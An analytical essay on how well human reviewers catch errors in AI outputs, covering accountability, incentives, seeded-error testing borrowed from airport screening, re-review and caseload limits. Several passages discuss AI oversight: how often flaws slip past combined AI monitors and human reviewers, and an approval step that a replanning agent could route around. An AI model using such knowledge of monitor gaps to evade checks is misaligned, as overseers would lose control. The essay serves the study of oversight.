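Students and online workers know less than professionals and have less to lose. Beck and colleagues paid participants £1.95 to check the emissions tables, and nobody would suffer if they got one wrong. But radiologists, doctors and teachers have made similar mistakes, so it is hard to dismiss those of students and online workers as carelessness.

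Experiments with professionals also have limits, because their conditions differ from those in practice. An AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases, or in ten cases in a row, is much worse than most that a hospital would buy. Frequent errors should make people suspicious, so reviewers might catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. But doctors might catch more errors in a clinic than they did in the heart-sound experiment, which gave them only a recording and a few facts about the patient. In a clinic they could have examined the patient, read his history or ordered another test.

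Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. Patel calls this a reduction "from AI exposure", but both groups had the AI. The trial shows that wrong suggestions are worse than right ones, which is less surprising, and it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

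Doctors using a familiar tool in their ordinary work have rejected bad advice far more often than the radiologists reading mammograms did. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs to control the heartbeat and thin the blood.

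Doctors learn to read these traces themselves, and they can check a patient's pulse. That fits the emissions table results, where people were good at catching errors they could check against something in front of them. This pattern is also the best reason to doubt that a single catch rate applies to human review in general, since the same person may catch four in five errors of one kind and fewer than one in three of another.

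### Answering for mistakes

Some experiments support the argument that a named reviewer will do better if she has to answer for her mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students an automated aid and made some of them accountable for their work. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. The benefit depended on what they had to answer for, so it may not extend to reviewers who are held to account mainly for how many files they finish. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, lists this among several studies in which accountability improved performance or reduced bias, but notes that little of the research involves machines.

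*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* also reports a benefit from accountability. Fifty-two students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. So accountability seems to have helped more when the aid was less reliable, which is when an organisation most needs its reviewers.

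In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues got a different result with professional pilots, who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

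A sense of responsibility may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may just feel more responsible. The researchers found this link after the experiment, so they can't tell which. Pilots already answer to their airlines, passengers and regulators, so a researcher's request for an explanation may add very little. A student who has never had to justify a decision has more room to improve, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the student results to doctors.

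Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability research helps explain why the results vary. They distinguished *process accountability*, in which people answer for how they made a decision, from *outcome accountability*, in which they answer for how it turned out. Process accountability is more likely to make people weigh the evidence fairly, while outcome accountability can lead them to defend what they have already done.

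Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will have to explain it to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. That person's own opinion also needs to be unknown, because people tend to say what they know their audience wants to hear. Writing about algorithms in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla similarly say that accountability often increases effort, but that decisions can get worse when people anticipate what a third party would prefer.

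Many reviewers of AI outputs work under the opposite conditions. They usually see the AI's answer before forming an opinion. Their managers may have chosen the system and may want the queue to shrink, so reviewers can guess that their managers would prefer approval. They hear about outcomes only when somebody complains. Making reviewers more accountable to those managers could lead them to approve more outputs.

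An employer could instead pick a few cases at random and ask a reviewer to explain how she reached each decision, whatever she decided and however it turned out. This would be process accountability, and it would treat approvals and challenges alike. But the person asking would have to know enough to recognise a bad explanation, and reviewers could learn to write good explanations without checking more carefully.

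Some workers say they have too little accountability. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports on a March 2026 paper about service workers who didn't check AI-generated content. The main reason they gave was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. In the model described earlier, these workers lost almost nothing by approving a wrong output, so they had no reason of their own to check.

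### Money, time and the work of objecting

An employer could also pay people to be careful. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect on how many errors they caught. The bonus was more than a third of the basic payment, but a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5p, so this is a weak test of larger rewards. Earlier studies of online workers that the researchers cite had mixed results.

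A larger bonus might still not help reviewers catch the errors that mattered most. Money and blame can only make people look for longer, and some errors take expertise to catch. Reviewers who don't understand the rules for counting emissions can't catch a violation by trying harder. Beck and colleagues also suspect that many were already doing their best.

The idea that time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors is better supported by theory than by direct evidence. AHRQ, the US agency that supports research on healthcare quality, says automation bias is worse under time pressure or a high workload. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which Beck and colleagues cite, people stuck more closely to an AI's answer when they had less time to decide. Neither source shows how many more errors a clinician would catch with ten minutes per file instead of five.

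The clearest test of how the work involved in objecting affects reviewers comes from the emissions tables. Some participants had to type in the correct number when they marked a claim as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Accepting a claim took one click for both groups. This resembles the Home Office's rule that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, but unlike the Home Office documents, the experiment measured the effect of the extra work.

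People who had to type a correction made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong claims and rejected fewer right ones, as they would if their threshold for challenging a claim had gone up. The effect was small. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in one analysis, at 68% compared with 66%, and no different in another that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

If a wrong approval and a mistaken challenge do equal harm, the extra paperwork of asking for a correction doesn't reduce accuracy, and it gives the employer a usable answer. But in the earlier example, a wrong approval did about 17 times as much harm as a mistaken challenge. At that ratio, preventing ten mistaken challenges wouldn't justify letting even one more error through.

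### Does fear of blame make people miss errors?

These experiments show that people miss errors, but they are much weaker evidence that fear is the reason. Online workers who wrongly contradicted an AI about a company's emissions did not risk a manager's anger, and students assessing imaginary tissue samples did not risk a lawsuit. Both groups still followed wrong advice. People can therefore approve bad outputs even when they have no reason to fear objecting, and an organisation that removes every penalty for objecting should expect its reviewers to keep missing many errors.

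Fear could still make reviewers worse at catching errors. The accountability experiments don't settle this, because they generally held people accountable for their overall performance, which raises the penalty for wrong approvals as well as wrong challenges. In the earlier model, doubling both penalties made the reviewer check more but barely changed her challenge threshold. Critics describe a different pressure, in which a reviewer suffers for contradicting the AI but not for agreeing with it.

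Goulas and colleagues looked for a related cause by asking the Greek teachers what they thought of whoever had suggested the mark. They report that views about the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and views about its responsibility for about 47%. The two shares overlap, so they can't be added together. The proposed explanation for the role of responsibility is that teachers let a harsh mark stand because they see the AI as answerable for it.

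The evidence for this is weak. The teachers answered these questions after giving their marks, so they may have been justifying those marks, and Goulas and colleagues call the analysis only suggestive. They also explain the deference to harsh marks by saying that teachers thought the AI more competent than a colleague, which is hard to reconcile with their report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower.

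The bail judges followed more recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, which is better evidence that pressure changes decisions. But nobody had planted errors in their cases, so the researchers couldn't count how many mistakes the judges noticed and let pass.

An experiment could test whether pressure keeps reviewers from reporting errors or also from looking for them. Reviewers would check outputs containing planted errors and privately record how likely each output is to be wrong. Some would lose money for a wrong approval, some for a wrong challenge, and some for either. If those penalized only for wrong challenges are as suspicious of the planted errors as the others but object to fewer of them, the penalty is keeping them quiet. If they are less suspicious too, it has also stopped them from looking. In the heart-sound experiment, which used part of this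 design, half of the doctors and students gave an answer before they saw the AI's. Some then abandoned correct answers, even though they had nobody to fear.

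## Proposals for making challenge cheaper, and how they have fared

Many proposals try to change more than the penalties for objecting, because removing those penalties won't help a reviewer who hasn't noticed anything wrong. In the earlier model, a reviewer loses A for approving a wrong output, D for challenging a right one, c for each challenge and k for each check. The table shows what each proposal would change and where the closest evidence comes from.

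| Proposal | What it changes | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company liability | Lowers A and D | Borrowed: English hospitals |
| No-fault compensation | Lowers A and D | Borrowed: medical injuries in New Zealand |
| Protection for recorded disagreement | Lowers D, raises c | Borrowed: company law |
| Telling courts the AI's error rates | Lowers A and D | Mock lawsuits over AI-assisted scans |
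| Equal paperwork | Adds a cost to approving | An experiment on AI claims that made correcting harder |
| Caseload limits | Lowers k | Borrowed: airport screening |
| Authority to stop a system | Lowers D | Borrowed: aircraft carriers |
| Protected reporting | Lowers A for errors she admits | Borrowed: aviation |
| Feedback on outcomes | Corrects her idea of how often the AI is wrong | Programmers reviewing AI-written code |
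| Seeded errors | Makes errors more common and misses more costly | Borrowed: airport screening |
| Blind re-review | Raises A | Borrowed: breast screening |

Evidence from another field can show that a measure is workable, but it can't show that reviewers of AI outputs would catch more errors.

### Changing who pays

Htin and *Humans Outside the Loop* both argue for moving liability away from the reviewer. If the hospital or company pays for the harm, she has less reason to fear a lawsuit, whatever she decides. England's health service already does much of this, because a patient harmed in hospital normally claims against the organisation that runs it, not the doctor. But the doctor can still have to answer to her employer and the General Medical Council, so she has other reasons to worry.

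Company liability doesn't by itself make a reviewer more willing to object. Halving both A and D raises her challenge threshold from 40% to 47%, as in the discussion of just culture. The reform has to work by giving the company a reason to provide her with more time and better records. That reason is weak if few victims claim. If a wrong approval does 100 units of harm but only one victim in twenty claims, the company expects to pay 5. If every challenge costs it 1 unit and a mistaken one costs 5 more, the company will want its reviewers to approve unless they are at least 60% sure the output is wrong.

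New Zealand has had no-fault compensation since 1974. A public scheme pays people for injuries from medical treatment whether or not anyone was careless, and in return they mostly can't sue for compensation. A similar scheme for AI would help patients who could never prove that a reviewer or a developer was at fault. But if the scheme pays for everything, hospitals would be like the users in De Chiara and colleagues' model who bear none of the harm and so stop checking. The scheme could charge hospitals more when their patients claim more, but that would also give them a reason to hide errors. Such a scheme would be hard to extend to job applicants, since nobody knows what the lost job was worth or whether the applicant would have got it.

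A narrower law could protect a reviewer who disagreed with the AI and wrote down her reasons at the time. Similarly, under American company law, courts rarely second-guess directors' bad decisions if the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith. This protection would remove the 3 units of D that come from contradicting the AI, lowering the reviewer's threshold from 40% to 25%. But if writing down her reasons takes 2 units of effort, as in the Home Office example, the threshold rises to 42%, slightly higher than with no protection. With a one-line note that takes half a unit, it would be 29%.

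Such a law would also protect people who override a good system for a bad reason, as long as they record the reason. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm could presumably have recorded plausible reasons for their decisions.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong made them much more forgiving in the mock lawsuits over a missed brain bleed. In a real trial, the lawyers would argue over which figure to use. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, of which 10 show a bleed, and flags 9 of those 10 along with 30 healthy scans. The patient's lawyer can truthfully say that the AI read about 97% of the scans correctly, and the radiologist's lawyer can truthfully say that 77% of its flags were false. A provider's overall accuracy figure doesn't give the jury the rate it needs. That rate is how often flags are false if the radiologist dismissed a flag, or how often all-clears are wrong (here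 about once in 960) if she trusted an all-clear.

### Changing the work

If approving an output took as much paperwork as objecting to it, reviewers would no longer approve it just to avoid a form. Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that extra work discourages objections, but they didn't test what happens when approving takes extra work too.

The idea isn't yet standard advice. When the EDPS lists what reviewers' training should cover, it says they may need to explain why they rejected an output but doesn't mention explaining an approval.

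Equal paperwork can also take a lot of time, because most decisions are approvals. If a reviewer approves 980 outputs, rejects 20 and spends two minutes explaining each decision, she spends 40 minutes on the rejections and nearly 33 hours on the approvals. She will probably start pasting in the same sentence. Explaining only a random 5% of her decisions, the form of process accountability described earlier, would take her about 100 minutes, and objecting would still require no more paperwork than approving.

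Caseload limits lower k, since a reviewer with fewer files loses less by spending time on one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose a maximum load for each reviewer that depends on how risky the work is. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause its less important AI agents or add reviewers. This is better than telling people to take their time, because the software has to wait for the reviewer.

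Airports have had a limit of this kind for years. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes during that time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. The detection rate fell by only 2% at first, then fell faster as the shift went on. A 20-minute limit addresses tiredness but doesn't stop screeners from rushing, so a company would also need to limit cases per hour.

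Such limits are expensive. If reviewers spend 12 minutes per file instead of 5, the company needs 2.4 times as many of them, or patients wait longer. Reviewers also may not use the extra time well, since slower participants in the emissions experiment were no more accurate than faster ones in a simple comparison. A limit also does little if managers still reward volume. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

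### Stopping a system, and admitting mistakes

Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to stop an AI agent, pause its work, remove its access to tools or undo what it has done. Such authority works on an aircraft carrier because superiors don't punish a sailor for a mistaken stop. In an office, a reviewer's command may not actually stop the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tracing a proposed action through the approval step to check whether a rejection blocks every route, and whether an agent that changes its plan has to ask for approval again. The author's own approval queue failed this audit.

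Even a working stop button is risky if each reviewer acts only on what she has seen. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, as expected, and 20 reviewers each check 50 of its outputs. Each reviewer has about an 8% chance of seeing three or more errors, which might look to her like a breakdown, and there is about an 80% chance that at least one reviewer will see that many. If every reviewer can shut the system down on that evidence, they will often stop it while it is working normally, and managers will soon discourage them from using the button. It would be safer to let each reviewer hold back her own case and report the errors to someone who can combine the reports.

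Protected reporting, as in aviation, comes too late to help a reviewer object, but an office can often still correct the mistake. If a clinician realises on Thursday that she wrongly refused a treatment on Monday, a report could reopen the case before the patient gives up. For that to work, the scheme has to lead to a correction as well as a lesson for other reviewers. It also mustn't always cancel the penalty for approving without checking, or a reviewer could skim every file and report whatever came to light.

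### Telling reviewers how they did

Researchers have tried giving feedback to people who review AI outputs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functions. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done.

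| When participants met a hidden defect | Fixed it |
|---|---|
| In the first three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| In the last three, after seeing their results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Immediately after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The improvement from 28% to 51% is encouraging, but every participant got the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of it. The researchers varied the task order, so it's unlikely that the later tasks were just easier.

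The bottom two rows suggest that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly. The numbers are very small, and the hidden defects differed a lot in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of those in one task and only 8% in another. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the gap is real, a yearly report on a reviewer's mistakes would make her more careful for only a short time.

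Feedback also didn't teach participants when to doubt themselves. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect. Their average confidence barely fell after they saw their results. An employer therefore can't rely on reviewers to ask for help when they need it.

Outside a laboratory, the employer often doesn't know the outcome either. Since few patients appeal, feedback based only on appeals could make a clinician more confident without good reason.

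### What airports learned from fake guns

Seeded errors avoid this problem because the employer knows the right answer in advance. Airports have used them for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing *threat image projection*, which adds pictures of guns and other threats to X-ray images of real bags. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent.

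When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows her whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she looks at the real bag again; otherwise, staff search the bag.

In the model, seeding errors gives a reviewer a reason to keep checking a good AI. Earlier, she stopped checking when the AI's error rate fell to 1%, and all 10 wrong outputs in every 1,000 got through. Suppose her employer adds 30 seeded errors, and missing one is as bad for her as missing a real one. Now 40 of 1,030 outputs are wrong, or 3.9%, just above the 3.7% at which checking is worthwhile for her. She checks everything again and catches 6 of the 10 real errors. This only works if she can't tell the seeded errors from the real ones.

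Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million projected images of fictional threats in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. 728 screeners at a European airport had seen the images over four years. The researchers compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did better on the images were also more likely to pass the covert tests, so scores on the images are useful. But screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so a screener who finds 90% of the images will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats.

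One likely reason is that some of the images look unrealistic. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought this of about a third of them, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Screeners may also come to recognise pictures they have seen before. The average detection rate rose over the four years, but this could be because screeners improved or because the images became familiar, so the study doesn't show that seeding makes people better at finding real threats.

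### How many seeded errors are enough?

A company that tries this with its own reviewers will probably start small. Suppose a reviewer sees 30 seeded errors and catches 24, or 80%. She might have been lucky or unlucky with those 30. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share she caught, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Out of 100 real errors, she might miss 10 or 37. Her employer can't tell from this test whether she is excellent or mediocre.

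With 300 seeded errors and 240 caught, the interval narrows to between 75% and 84%. The employer needs to show each reviewer about 290 seeded errors to have a good chance of distinguishing one who catches 80% from one who catches 70%. If it seeds three errors per 100 real outputs and a reviewer handles 30 outputs a day, reaching 290 takes well over a working year.

The airport data support the same conclusion. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. They found that reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, took about 125 images per screener on average. Reaching 0.9, which they consider ideal when the score affects someone's job, took about 480. The average screener saw only 345 in six months. Yet the EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a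 threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores.

Small tests are more useful for judging a whole office than one reviewer. If 20 reviewers each see 30 seeded errors, the company can use the 600 results to estimate the office's overall detection rate to within a few percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the reviewers differ a lot. That is enough to tell whether the review works, and it gives nobody a reason to punish a reviewer for missing six errors.

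Planting errors in an AI's output is harder than pasting a gun into a picture of a suitcase. Somebody has to invent a wrong refusal that fits the rest of the patient's file, and make sure it never reaches the patient even if the reviewer approves it. The easiest errors to invent are wrong dates and numbers, which people already catch fairly well. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying real past cases. Experts with plenty of time would first work out the right answers, and the company would then measure how many errors its reviewers catch at their normal pace.

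The test also has to cover everything that happens to an output before a person sees it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that leading AI developers plant flaws throughout the work of their AI agents and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose the monitors catch 90% of flaws and people catch 60% of those they see. If people review everything independently, 4% of flaws get through. If they see only what the monitors flag, and have to confirm each flag, 46% get through. A company that tested only its reviewers would measure the same 60% catch rate in both cases.

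### Looking again at approvals

Blind re-review of a sample of approvals uses real errors rather than invented ones. It also gives the first reviewer more reason to avoid a careless approval, since the second review may catch it even if no patient complains. The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, but the nurses' primed double-checks show why that person shouldn't see the first answer.

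The EDPS also warns that re-reviewing a sample may come too late to prevent harm and does not help people whose cases fall outside the sample. The regulator suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 approvals are wrong, and 15 of those are among the 200 about which the AI was least confident. A random sample of 100 contains 2 wrong approvals on average, while 100 from the uncertain group contain 7 or 8. But if the company samples only the uncertain group, it learns nothing about the other 800, where the AI may be confidently wrong, so it should still pick some cases at random.

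### Dropping individual review

If these tests show that reviewers catch almost nothing, the company could stop asking them to review each case and use the time to test the system before use, audit its results and handle appeals. Reid and colleagues propose a partial version, in which automatic rules handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, while people review those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to do serious harm. Anthropic has done something similar in Claude Code by letting a classifier decide most permission requests.

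*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small illustration of why people might welcome this. Experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. These were design workshops, so they show what reviewers disliked, but not how many errors each approach would have caught.

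The earlier model shows when dropping review makes sense. Take the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly challenges 2% of sound outputs, and count the harm to everybody. Per 1,000 outputs:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Harm prevented, less the cost of filing | Cost of mistaken challenges | Cost of checking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 594 | 119 | 200 | 275 |
| 0.3% | 178 | 120 | 200 | −141 |

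At the lower error rate, the time would do more good elsewhere, provided that the company really spends it elsewhere.

People who value individual review have good reason to distrust appeals and audits as replacements. Suppose an AI recommends refusing 1,000 patients, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer would correct 30 of these errors before they affected anybody. Without her, appeals would correct 2 or 3 if one patient in twenty appealed, and an audit of 100 random cases would find about 5 more. Most of the 50 patients would have been better off with the reviewer, unless the audit finds a common fault that the provider can fix for everyone. Appeals also favour patients who have the time, health and confidence to complain. Michigan's fraud system let people respond through a questionnaire, but many never saw it.

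They also object that a patient deserves to have somebody consider his case, even if that person rarely changes the result. Detection rates don't answer this objection. But the argument only supports a reviewer who reads the file, and a clinician who signs refusals in batches gives the patient very little consideration.

A company could make review useless and then cite the results as a reason to abolish it. Reviewers who get ten seconds per file will fail almost any test. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge for themselves. The replayed cases that Reid and colleagues suggest could also help. If the same reviewers catch 70% of errors when they have plenty of time but 15% at their normal pace, the pace is a problem, and the company should fix it before deciding that people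 have nothing to add.

Finally, auditors and appeal officers need to know what a good decision looks like, and they usually learn that by making decisions. Reid and colleagues propose reserving a share of cases for humans to decide themselves, partly to maintain those skills. If the AI is more accurate, people whose cases are reserved get worse decisions so that somebody can still check everyone else's.
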